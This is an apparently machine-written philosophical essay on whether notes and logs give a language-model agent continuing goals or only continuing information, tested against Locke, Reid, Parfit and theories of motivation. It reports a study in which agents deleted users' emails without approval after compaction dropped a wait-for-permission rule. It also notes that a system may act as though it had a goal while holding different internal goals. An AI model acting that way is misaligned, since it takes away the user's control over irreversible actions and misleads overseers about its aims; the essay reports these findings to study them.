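# Whether external memory gives a language-model agent continuing goals or only continuing information

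## How agents use external memory, and what the question asks

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It reads files, runs commands, searches the web and sends messages until it finishes or something stops it. Many jobs take longer than a model can work in one stretch, so engineers split them into separate runs and have each run leave notes, logs or summaries for the next. Long-lived agents have also reached consumers. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, which keep working on a user's projects after the user closes the chat and carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Teams.

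Each run of such an agent starts from scratch and has only what it can read to go on. This gives less support than one might expect to the natural description of the agent as one worker who has been at the job all week and wants it finished. It also raises two questions. The first is whether the records carry a goal from run to run, or only information, which each run uses in whatever way it would have anyway. The second is whether the chain of runs is one agent that persists or several agents that share the same records.

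### What runs and what stays

The model at the centre of an agent is a mathematical function whose parameters, called weights, are set by training and do not change while the model is in use. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls it a stateless inference engine, meaning that it takes in text, produces text and retains nothing afterwards. An instance is one run of the model, from the text it starts with to its last output. An instance's context is all the text it can read at a given moment, and has a maximum length counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The models tested in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had limits between 400,000 and about a million tokens. A single long task can produce several hundred thousand tokens.

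The scaffold, also called the harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It starts each instance, gives it tools and selects the text that goes into its context. That text includes the standing prompt, which is the set of instructions that stays the same every time, whatever is in memory.

Very little of this needs to run continuously. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with three separate parts: a log of everything that has happened, a loop that calls the model, and a sandbox where code runs. If the loop crashes, a new one starts, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the loop can set up another. The log, a text record, is the only part guaranteed to be kept. External memory is text of this sort, stored outside the model's weights where later instances can read it. Instances that read and write the same external memory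 form a lineage.

### One turn of the memory cycle

The 2026 survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one, a job that will take a week and many instances.

On Monday the scaffold starts an instance with the standing prompt, the company's request and a list of tools. If the developers have switched on the feature that Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents, the standing prompt also contains an instruction, in capitals, to view the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context might reset at any moment. The directory is empty, so the instance gets to work. When it wants to keep something it outputs a request to create a file, and the scaffold carries the request out. By the end it has left three notes:

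- a fact: "the old table has duplicate rows"
- a plan: "finish the move by Friday, use method B"
- a statement of value: "I care about never losing a customer's record"

Some information is already lost, because the instance looked through thousands of rows and wrote only one line about duplicates, without recording which rows they were or how it could tell. An agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what will come up next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares this problem to Kierkegaard's remark that we live life forward and understand it backward.

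When the context fills up, the scaffold has the model summarise the work so far, discards the old context and starts a fresh one from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and whatever resumes from the summary is a new instance. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90 to 99 per cent of the tokens, and that two runs may not keep the same information. The loss is worse when compaction is badly timed. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web research case in which compaction interrupted a line of reasoning and removed four facts the agent had already verified, so the model had to guess.

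The prompts that request these summaries differ in the reader they specify. The one in *FOCUS* (2026) includes the sentence "You are writing notes to your future self", while the one in *RECAP* (2026) requests a handoff summary "for another agent". *FOCUS* then puts the notes into the new context as the model's own earlier turn, and *RECAP* puts its summary in a message from the user. The operation is otherwise much the same. The engineers have in effect written opposite answers to the identity question into their prompts, but neither wording is evidence about the answer.

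Summaries lose some kinds of information more than others. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, stated once, in the opening message. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. A summary of a summary cannot restore a rule that the earlier one dropped, so the losses build up. Models varied a lot. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries lost 6.2 per cent of users' requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of their instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can recover the goal and its progress by re-reading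 its own files, whereas a rule from the conversation exists nowhere else.

Losing a rule can change what an agent does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to wait for permission before acting. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Restating the instruction reduced the number to 13, so forgetting explained most of the unapproved deletions but not all of them. In their wider tests, largely with open-weight models, summaries kept 17 per cent of such instructions, compared with 81 per cent of user constraints in the real sessions of Salle and colleagues, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model and the setting. Neither group tested statements of value. But "I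 care about never losing a customer's record" looks more like a rule about how to work than a description of the product, and if it existed only in the conversation, it would probably be the most likely of the three notes to be lost.

Saving it to a file helps, but the file can be rewritten or go out of date. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and curates the memories. Wednesday's instance may therefore read a sentence that Monday's instance never wrote. And if someone cleans up the old table, the note about duplicates becomes false, and later instances look for a problem that no longer exists. Bronsdon's *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (2026) reports a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent with a memory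 that only accumulated scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

Finally, the text has to get back into a context. *Repository memory*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, separates files that load into every session from archives that an agent searches when it has some reason to. The statement of value could sit in an archive for months without effect, because an instance that is not already worried about lost records has little reason to search for it. The slides also recommend turning a rule into an automatic check wherever possible. A test that blocks deletion of the old table until the row counts match would protect the customers' records even if no instance had ever read about caring for them.

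The next instance starts with "no memory of what came before", in Anthropic's words, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. It opens the directory, reads the three notes, works out what "method B" must have meant, does some of the job and updates the files.

### Why two instances might act alike

Suppose the new instance carries on with the move, uses method B and takes great care over the records. The obvious explanation is that it read the notes, but there are others. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, take the unit of analysis to be a configured system

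$$S = (M, H, E, U),$$

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates the work. Their harness covers both prompts and memory, and for the present question those two have to come apart. That leaves five possible sources of likeness.

- The weights. Both instances are runs of one model. If training made that model careful with other people's data, both will be careful, and the statement of value may merely describe what the model does anyway.
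- The standing prompt. A developer's line such as "protect customer data" reaches every instance, with or without notes.
- The notes themselves.
- The half-finished work. The new database already holds most of the tables, and a script for method B lies next to it. A contractor who had never seen the notes would probably carry on from there.
- A user who repeats the request. If a manager types "please go on with the move" every morning, the goal arrives fresh every morning. Scaffolds can do this automatically. In *RECAP* the original task prompt stays in the context after each compaction, so an agent there could stick to its task through thirty summaries even if none of them mentioned it.

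An observer cannot separate these causes just by watching the lineage work, because they usually all favor the same behavior. It is more informative to change one at a time, for example by deleting the notes but leaving the database alone, editing "method B" to "method C", giving the same files to another company's model, or skipping the morning message. Even then the causes are not fully independent, because a note affects behavior only through the weights of the model that reads it, and the same sentence might change one model's behavior but not another's.

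"Persistence" is ambiguous here. Zhu and Cai point out that conversation context, a resumable task record, a learned skill and durable authority are not interchangeable. For example, the new instance can inherit the plan to retire the old table without inheriting permission to delete it.

### Information continuity and goal continuity

Information continuity means that later instances can read what earlier ones recorded. This is easy to check, since the file is there and the instance can open it. Goal continuity means that later instances pursue a goal because earlier ones did, and adjust their methods to achieve it. An auditor who reads the three notes has all of the information, including that someone planned to finish by Friday, but reading them doesn't make her plan to do anything.

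One outward sign that an instance has gone beyond the auditor's position is that it finds new means when the old ones fail. William James gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings press forever against a card that covers the magnet, but Romeo, whose end is fixed but whose path can vary, soon finds a way round a wall to Juliet. As Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel later divided the idea into plasticity, which is reaching the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence, which is staying on course despite disturbances. Nagel thought a further condition was needed to exclude cases like a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

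In the database example, suppose method B breaks on Thursday. An instance that reports the failure and stops has, as far as anyone can see, only followed an instruction. If it instead works out a method C and still aims for Friday, it is treating B as a means to an end. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of recovery with a library of over four thousand functions, some of which became unavailable partway through a task that could still be solved without them. Agents struggled to find backup plans, though the models of 2025 are a poor guide to current ones.

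The agent should also keep pursuing its goal when distracted. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small model move through a grid to a goal square. When they removed the locked door from the grid but left its key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists long-term commitment among agents' difficulties, with distraction and inherited goal drift (departure over time from the original objective) among the causes.

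A failure on either test might come from a weak goal or simply from a weak model. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take ability out of the measurement. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{random}}}.$$

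Each S is an expected score on the task: the agent's own score, the score from acting at random, and the score the agent could reach by fully using its abilities, which the researchers estimate from separate subtasks. A value of 1 means that the agent fully used its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. An incompetent agent that does its best can therefore score 1. The formula takes the goal as given and does not address where it came from, which is the question for a lineage.

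An inherited end should also compete with other ends. If finishing by Friday would mean abandoning forty damaged records, the plan conflicts with the statement of value, and an instance that misses the deadline to repair the records has given the value some weight. If the statement never changes a choice that requires giving something up, it is hard to see what it does beyond informing. Competition also means that an end can lose. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, count "coherent abandonment" among the proper endings of goal-directed behaviour. An instance that drops the move because the company has cancelled it is doing nothing wrong, and a test that rewarded persistence alone would wrongly fail it.

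Last, the pursuit has to depend on the note. An experimenter can test this by deleting "I care about never losing a customer's record", holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the care disappears. Without this dependence, two careful instances may just be two runs of a careful model. Dependence is not sufficient, since deleting the fact about duplicates would also change behaviour, and nobody would call that fact a goal. If the note and the weights would each have been enough to produce the care, deleting the note changes nothing, even though the note may have contributed while it was there. An experimenter can partly avoid this problem by writing in a goal that the model would not have adopted unprompted.

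All of these marks are behavioural, and behaviour can mislead. Arghal and colleagues note that a system may act as though it had the expected goal when that is useful to it, even if its internal goals are quite different, so they also examined the model's internal activations. Okasha raises a more basic doubt about whether animals and their parts literally have goals or whether it is only helpful to talk as if they do. The marks can show that a lineage behaves as if it had a continuing goal, but whether a written sentence could ever amount to a desire is a question for the philosophy of motivation.

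### Goals and identity can come apart

Goal continuity does not settle whether the lineage is one agent. An engineer leaving a company can write notes that lead her successor to take up her project wholeheartedly, find new methods when the old ones fail and defend it against other priorities. The goal has continued, but there are still two engineers. Someone can also give up a lifelong ambition and remain the same person. So an experiment in which a new instance still meets the Friday deadline by inventing method C is evidence about goals. Concluding that the same agent did it requires a further premise, such as a theory that links of memory and intention make a later person identical with an earlier one, together with an argument that notes are the right kind of link.

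Definitions of agency can hide the difference between continuing goals and continuing information. Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal", and he builds both persistence and goal-directedness into his account of agency. On that account, a lineage that passed on facts but no goals would hardly count as an agent. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes a long task, which ends when its one objective is resolved, from a long-lived setting, in which preferences, artifacts, decisions and procedures outlast any single objective. A persistent assistant in such a setting would finish the database move on Friday and start on the invoices on Monday, so the goal of moving the records cannot be what makes it the same assistant on both days.

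## Memory and psychological-continuity theories applied to agents that read notes

Arguing from a continuing goal to a continuing agent requires a theory of persistence, an account of what makes a thing at one time the very same thing as something at another time. Philosophers have developed such theories mainly for people. The most promising ones for a lineage explain persistence by psychological links such as memory rather than by the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century hold some version of this view, on which a future being is you if it inherits its mental features from you in the right way.

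The word "same" can mean qualitatively identical or numerically identical. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, and so qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one red, it looks different but is numerically the same ball. Two instances of one model may likewise be qualitatively identical, but the question about a lineage is one of numerical identity.

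Applying these theories to software also presupposes that an instance has beliefs and intentions. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, grants this on the functionalist view that a state counts as a belief if it plays the causal role that beliefs play, whatever it is made of. A sceptic can read "belief" as "state that works like a belief", and most of the arguments below about links between instances will still hold.

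### Consciousness in place of substance

The tradition starts with John Locke, who defined a person in *An essay concerning human understanding* as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. On his account, a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness of past actions, whatever carries that consciousness. If a prince's soul, with all its memories of princely life, moved into a cobbler's body, the resulting person would be the prince and would be accountable for the prince's acts. Conversely, if two consciousnesses with no access to each other ran the same body, one by day and the other by night, that body would house two persons.

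On Locke's theory, the prince remains the same person when his consciousness moves into the cobbler's body, so it does not matter to a lineage that Monday's instance ran in one data centre and Wednesday's in another. Shared weights, however, would not make the two instances one person. Locke's day-man and night-man share a body but are two persons because they do not share a consciousness. Sharing a soul is not enough either. Locke imagined a man who had the soul Nestor had at the siege of Troy but no consciousness of anything Nestor did, and thought he was no more Nestor than if a few particles of Nestor's body had become part of his. Weights are in a similar position to that soul. Two instances that shared weights but no record would be two persons, if they were persons at all, so whatever unites Monday's instance with Wednesday's has to come through the notes.

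The notes probably do not satisfy Locke's memory theory, which requires a person to be able to repeat the idea of a past action "with the same consciousness it had of it at first". Monday's instance went through thousands of rows. Wednesday's instance has the note "the old table has duplicate rows", so it knows what Monday's instance found, but it does not remember going through the rows.

Locke also saw that a mind might remember as its own an action that another agent performed. He could find no contradiction in this and trusted God's goodness to prevent it. Scaffolds do not rule out this error. Some, like *FOCUS*, present notes as the model's own earlier words, though any process with access to the file can write a note in the first person.

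### Chains of notes

Thomas Reid published the standard objection to the memory theory of identity in 1785. He imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes a young officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. Later he is a general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory makes identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

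A lineage of agent instances can lose direct memory of its earlier work within a week, whereas a person takes decades. Suppose Wednesday's instance reads Monday's notes about a search that found duplicates, deals with the duplicates, and deletes the line about them. Friday's instance reads only the edited file, which records Wednesday's work but not Monday's search. Given how many rules went missing over thirty summaries in the tests by Salle and colleagues, this will be normal for a long-running agent.

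The usual repair is to count indirect chains of memory as connections. *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* says that overlapping strands of memory can make two people identical even if the later one remembers nothing of the earlier one's experiences. Friday's instance then connects to Monday's through Wednesday's. This criterion is consistent but easy to satisfy. After enough rewriting, the file might contain no fact, plan or value that Monday's instance recorded, and the lineage would still count as one agent, even if it had lost every goal it started with.

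Chains of memory can also have gaps. Suppose Tuesday's instance works for four hours and crashes before saving a note. No later instance has any memory link to it, so on a pure memory theory it was never part of the lineage's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about dreamless sleep. Nobody can remember anything from it, so the memory criterion implies that the person asleep in your bed last night was someone else. That conclusion is absurd for people but less obviously absurd for Tuesday's instance, although the tables it copied are still in the new database.

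### Who "I" refers to in a note

Another objection is that memory presupposes the identity it is supposed to create. To remember paying a fine is to remember paying it yourself, so nobody can tell real memories from apparent ones without first establishing who paid. Butler argued in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736) that consciousness of personal identity cannot constitute that identity, just as knowledge cannot constitute the truth it is knowledge of.

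The third of Monday's notes reads, "I care about never losing a customer's record." Wednesday's instance may be the agent that wrote this, reading its own commitment, or it may be a different agent that could mistake a predecessor's commitment for its own. The text and its effect on the reader are the same in both cases. Butler thought that anyone who rested identity on consciousness alone would have to treat tomorrow's self as "another like Self or Person coming in its Room". He meant this as a refutation, since no sane person thinks of his own future that way. But it is a reasonable description of a string of instances, and the use of "I" in a text file is no evidence against it.

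Butler allowed a weaker kind of sameness. When a man swears that a tree has stood in one place for fifty years, he means that it is the same tree for purposes of property and common life, even if none of its original particles remain. Butler would probably have let a company say, in this loose sense, that the same agent has been working all week.

In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) notes that a person can remember an event, in the ordinary sense, only if they were aware of it when it happened. He calls this the previous awareness condition. He then describes quasi-memory, which is like memory except that someone, not necessarily the person remembering, must have been aware of the event. Since quasi-memory does not presuppose identity, a theorist can use it to define identity without circularity.

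Quasi-memory allows a mistake that memory rules out. Someone who remembers shouting that Johnson should be impeached may have misremembered, but if her memory is full and accurate, she cannot be wrong about who was shouting. If she only quasi-remembers the shouting, it may have been another person's. Notes allow the same mistake. The note "I deleted the test tables" may be completely accurate, but Wednesday's instance may still be wrong to think that it did the deleting.

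The weakness also affects memories of sequences. In one of his examples, one person acts while quasi-remembering someone else's earlier action, and a later person quasi-remembers both actions as a single sequence. He adds that a quasi-memory of a stone rolling down a hill might combine the top half of one stone's descent with the bottom half of another's. Summaries of agents' work can go wrong in the same way. "Removed the duplicates, then copied the customer table" could describe the work of two instances on two different tables. A log with times and file names makes this confusion less likely than prose does.

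Although a lineage's notes share the main weakness of quasi-memory, they do not meet Shoemaker's criteria for it. He requires that memory-like knowledge not be inferred from present data, and he lists diaries first among such data.

Philosophers still disagree about quasi-memory itself. Daniel Morgan thinks it is a mistake to suppose that anyone could have a memory-like relation to another person's past. John McDowell has argued that accounts built on quasi-memory still face an objection like Butler's, and *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) criticises his argument.

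Vanbeveren-Lee (2025), in *Identity-Less Personal Past*, prefers a more radical way to avoid the circularity. On the simulation theory of memory, remembering and imagining are states of the same kind, and remembering is reliable because the mind monitors where its information comes from. The radical version does not require the rememberer to have experienced the event or the memory to be causally linked to it, so no identity condition remains to make the theory circular. A proponent could say that Wednesday's instance remembers Monday's search if it reliably reconstructs the search from the note, but would then have difficulty explaining why an auditor who reconstructs it from the same note does not remember it too.

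### Reading and remembering

Reid would have said that an instance reading a note is accepting testimony, not remembering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* explains that, for him, the belief involved in a memory rests on neither reasoning nor testimony. Its example is Jane, who believes that she had a third birthday party but doesn't remember it. Her belief is about her own past and is presumably true, but it is not a memory in Reid's sense. When Wednesday's instance reads a note about Monday's search, its belief that the search happened is much like Jane's belief about her party.

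C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the more exact modern test in their paper "Remembering" (1966). On their causal theory, someone remembers an event only if

- he experienced it,
- his present representation of it is accurate enough and comes about because of that experience, and
- the causation runs through a trace in him that preserves the content of the experience.

The requirement of a trace excludes cases like one of theirs, in which a man describes an accident to a friend, loses all memory of it in a second accident, and then hears the details back from the friend. His belief is accurate and his own experience is one of its causes, but he still does not remember the accident.

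Reading the notes is like hearing about an event from a friend rather than remembering it. Monday's instance writes down a little of what it found, and Wednesday's instance knows nothing else about it. The difference shows when someone asks a question the notes don't answer. A person who remembers a room can often say where the window was, even if she never put it into words. But if a colleague asks Wednesday's instance which rows were duplicated, it has to query the table, as any newcomer would.

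Within a run, a model relies on more than text. Following work by Beckmann and Butlin, Sekatskaya points out that the model's attention mechanism carries internal states forward from token to token, and she reads these as beliefs and intentions. This counts against the objection that a model only ever has text, so if reading notes is testimony, perhaps everything is. According to that objection, an instance at four o'clock has its three o'clock work only because the text is still in its context.

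A language model's internal states depend only on its weights and the text so far. If a scaffold gives a new instance of the same model every token that the old one read or produced, the new instance will recompute the same internal states, apart from small rounding differences. A complete log therefore preserves content about as well as a causal theorist could want, even if it sat on a disk overnight. Monday's three notes don't contain enough of the text for a new instance to recompute those states. For these agents, the boundary between memory and testimony probably falls between the full log and the summary, and it matters less whether the storage is inside or outside the model. Some philosophers would go further and count even a notebook as memory if its owner relies on it enough, as Otto does in a well-known example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers.

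The result depends on the reader having the same weights. *Further thoughts on memory* reports Marya Schechtman's view that a memory gets part of its content from the rest of the mind, so it loses some of that content when moved into a different mind. If she is right, a log should lose some of its content when another company's model reads it. The reply in the same work is that content depends on a subject's relations to the physical and social surroundings. On that view, "method B" could keep its meaning for a different model if it still refers to the same script.

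### Connections other than memory

Parfit counts intentions as well as memories as part of psychological continuity. In his best-known example, a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact Replica from new matter. In a later version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but with a damaged heart and a few days to live. He takes a little comfort in the thought that his Replica will finish the book he is writing. The Replica has all of the drafts and also, in the traveller's words, "all of my intentions". A half-finished database is like the drafts, but it is harder to tell whether Wednesday's instance also has the intention to finish it.

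He calls the direct links between mental states at different times psychological connections. They include the link between an experience and the memory of it, the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and the link that holds when a belief, desire or trait simply lasts. Connectedness comes in degrees, so he sets a threshold. Two people on successive days are strongly connected if

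$$C \ge \tfrac{1}{2} D,$$

where C is the number of direct connections between them and D is the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Relation R is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and he argues that R is what matters in survival. Identity also requires that the continuity not branch, a condition that a scaffold can break by giving one memory to two instances.

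A theory based on memory alone therefore requires less than Parfit's. Records of what happened might satisfy it even if the agent no longer wanted anything. Parfit also counts lasting desires and intentions that are later carried out, so goals contribute to continuity. No particular goal is essential, however, because his threshold applies only to the total number of connections. An agent could forget Friday's deadline and still be strongly connected to its earlier self in other ways.

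Sekatskaya sets a similar standard for digital agents. She argues that future agents would need an active memory that carries beliefs, intentions and dispositions across breaks in time, and core characteristics that change slowly if at all. Like the psychological theorists, she also requires a proper causal mechanism behind the continuity.

### Normal, reliable and arbitrary causes

Parfit distinguishes three versions of the causal condition on psychological continuity. On the narrow version, continuity must have its normal cause, which for people is the continued existence of the brain, so continuity through notes doesn't qualify. Someone who defends continuity across an agent's sessions might answer that reading and writing files is the normal cause for agents of this kind. But engineers can change how agents normally save their work with the next release, whereas the normal cause in humans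 is fixed by biology.

On the wide version, psychological continuity can have any reliable cause, so whether an agent persists depends partly on how well its scaffold and model are engineered. In tests by Salle and colleagues, some models' summaries dropped several times as many rules as others'. If such rules were typical of everything an agent has to pass on, the same scaffold might run one persisting agent with the better summariser and a series of successors with the worse one. This is odd, though perhaps no odder than human survival depending on a surgeon's skill.

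The widest version accepts any cause, and he favours it when the question is what matters in survival. His analogy is an unreliable treatment that cures only a few patients, for whom the cure is as good as one from a reliable treatment. Likewise, a plan that reached Wednesday's instance by luck, in a file that someone nearly deleted, would count for as much as one preserved by a flawless system.

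Many psychological-continuity theorists would not go that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they disagree even about brain-state transfer, in which a machine copies the entire mental contents of one brain into another. Shoemaker accepts it as a way for a person to change bodies, and Peter Unger rejects it. A theorist who rejects a complete copy is very unlikely to accept a page of notes. Someone who accepts the copy may still hesitate over the notes, because relaxing the causal condition does not increase the number of psychological connections.

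### Which connections run through the notes

By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, a later being is psychologically connected with you only if its mental states are as they are in large part because of yours. So for each feature of Wednesday's instance, we can ask whether it would have been different if Monday's instance had been different.

| Feature of Wednesday's instance | Main source | Would it differ if Monday's instance had differed? |
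|---|---|---|
| Belief that the old table has duplicates | Note | Yes |
| Recollection of searching the rows | None | No such recollection exists |
| Aim of finishing by Friday | Note, and perhaps a user who repeats the deadline | Yes, if the note is the only source |
| Use of method B | Note and half-written script | Yes |
| Care about customers' records | Weights, with the note as a possible addition | Probably not |
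| Knowledge of English and databases | Weights | No |
| Knowledge of the company's request | Scaffold | No |

Only a few rows pass. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary human day involves 10,000 direct connections. Strong connectedness then requires half of them, or 5,000. Monday's notes and a decent progress file might supply a hundred, counted generously. The similarities that the two instances share through the weights, such as grammar and manners, would number far more than 5,000. Whether the instances meet the threshold therefore depends almost entirely on whether similarities that come from the weights count as connections.

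There is good reason to think that a trait shared through training does not make two instances psychologically continuous. If training made the model careful, Wednesday's instance would have been just as careful had Monday's never run. The two instances are alike because of a common cause, as Locke's twins are. Locke says it would be unjust to punish one twin for what the other did, even if nobody could tell them apart.

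A person's traits usually persist because the person had them before. For example, you held most of this morning's beliefs while you were asleep last night, and you still hold them because you already did then. An agent's traits don't carry over from one instance to the next in this way. If a user talks Monday's instance into being careless for an afternoon, Wednesday's instance will start out as careful as ever, unless someone wrote the carelessness down.

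Counting these traits would also connect too many instances. While Monday's instance moves the database, the same weights may be running thousands of others, including one that is helping a stranger plan a wedding. If shared carefulness connects Monday's instance with Wednesday's, it connects Monday's just as strongly with the one helping to plan the wedding. The lineage would then be hardly more unified than the set of all instances running on those weights.

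A defender can point out that human character also depends on something that persists. A person's honest thoughts today do not get their honesty from yesterday's honest thoughts. Both come from the same brain, and nobody thinks this common cause undermines the person's continuity. A model's weights persist too, so the defender can ask why they should be treated differently.

The answer depends on whether the trait belongs to the model or to its instances. If the model is careful, and instances are only its periods of activity, then its care persists. But then what persists is the whole model, including the wedding planner, and the notes did not help it persist. If the instances are the things with beliefs and intentions, the common-cause problem remains. Weights also differ from brains. What a person does and thinks changes her brain and so partly shapes her later character, whereas Monday's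 instance does not change the weights at all.

Another reply is that causes do not matter so long as the traits reliably come back. The wide version of the causal condition may seem to support this, but in Parfit's teletransporter case the Replica's traits also depend on the traveller's. The Replica even has the cut that the traveller got while shaving that morning, and if the traveller had decided at breakfast to abandon his book, the Replica would have arrived with no intention of finishing it. Suppose instead that a factory on Mars makes honest, bookish men from a fixed template and receives no signal from Earth. It reproduces the type with perfect reliability, but an honest, bookish traveller would be unwise to let a machine destroy him just because the factory will make someone like him. The weights are like the factory, since they produce the same traits whatever happened in earlier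 sessions, while the notes are like a signal from those sessions, though one that carries very little.

If "any cause" is read broadly enough to include the factory, connectedness is no more than similarity, and Monday's instance is again continuous with the wedding planner. Reliable reproduction does matter to the company, which may care only that somebody careful handles its records every day. It gives the company a reason to trust the model's behaviour, but that reason would be just as good if every instance were a new agent.

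Even the connections that do run through the notes are less secure than the table suggests. The link between Monday's plan and Wednesday's use of method B runs from an intention to an act that carries it out. A general's order and a soldier's march are linked in the same way, and nobody concludes that the soldier is partly the general. For humans this is not a worry, because one obeyed order is negligible compared with the thousands of links within a single life. But most of a lineage's links resemble the obeyed order, so its defender cannot give the same answer and has to show that taking up a note differs from following an instruction, which causal dependence alone does not show.

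### Bodies and organisms

Other philosophers reject psychological-continuity theories. Parfit's physical criterion says that a person persists if enough of the same brain continues to exist and to be the brain of a living person, again without branching. Those who accept this criterion regard teletransportation as a way of dying. Animalists hold that human people are organisms, which exist as embryos before they have any psychology.

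The animalists' main argument is that psychological theories imply too many thinkers. On these theories, a person follows their brain into another body after a transplant. The human animal does not, so the person and the animal must be two different things. But a healthy human animal seems able to think, so there would be two thinkers wherever there appears to be one. The usual defence is to deny that human animals think, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as easy to say but hard to defend.

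Animalism is a claim about what human beings are, so it allows for intelligent robots that are people without being organisms, and it does not rule out a persisting artificial agent. But it does remove the analogy with human persistence as a reason to think a lineage persists. If human beings do not persist through memory and intention, then having something like memory and intention is not enough to show that a lineage persists as they do.

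Under a physical theory, an agent's identity would presumably depend on continuing hardware, and most lineages have little of it. Parfit describes a wooden ship whose repairers replace every plank over fifty years. It remains one ship because it stays physically continuous throughout. A lineage can move to another data centre overnight with only its files, which is more like sending a ship's logbook to a different ship than replacing its planks.

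## Whether written text can carry a motive

A defender of continuity through notes has to show that an instance that takes up a note does more than follow an instruction. That depends on what happens when Wednesday's instance reads "I care about never losing a customer's record". The sentence gives the instance information, but philosophers have argued for centuries about whether information alone can move anyone to act, and their distinctions apply directly to notes.

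### Direction of fit

Beliefs and desires differ in what has to change when they don't match the world. If you believe there is milk in the fridge and there is none, you should change the belief. If you want milk in the fridge and there is none, nothing is wrong with the desire, and you go and buy milk. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man walks round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both include butter and the man has bought margarine, the shopper has made a mistake in his shopping and the detective has made one in his list. Which kind of list it is depends on what its owner does when the list and the basket disagree, not on the words.

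Michael Smith later distinguished beliefs from desires by their dispositions. A belief that p tends to go away when its holder perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the holder to make p true. Suppose Wednesday's instance discovers that three customer records have vanished. A sensible instance corrects a line in the progress file such as "no records lost so far", which is now false. The statement of value should stay as it is and lead the instance to check the backups. If the instance instead changes it to "I used to care about never losing a record", it is treating the statement as a description that has turned out false.

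On the Humean view, belief alone never motivates. Action also requires a desire, which the belief shows how to satisfy. Two people can both believe that a warehouse is on fire, but the one who wants the insurance money will do nothing to stop it. Some philosophers disagree, and think that a belief such as "it would be wrong to do nothing" can move a person without any desire. Even if they are right, this does little to show that Monday's note can motivate, because the note isn't about right and wrong. It describes what its writer cares about, and people can believe such descriptions without being moved. A woman who finds "I want to be a vet" in the diary she kept at nine can believe that she meant it without now having any desire to go to veterinary school.

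A sentence that reports a desire is not itself a desire, and it influences action only if something in the reader makes it do so. The reader might obey the sentence, or act as someone who could have written it would. A bolder view is that the sentence and the system that uses it together make up a desire.

### Obeying the note

The simplest account is that the instance treats the note as an instruction. Training has given the model a general tendency to follow instructions in certain texts, and the instance takes "I care about never losing a customer's record" as an indirect request to protect the records. This fits the Humean picture, because the weights supply a general desire to comply and the note adds only a belief about what compliance requires.

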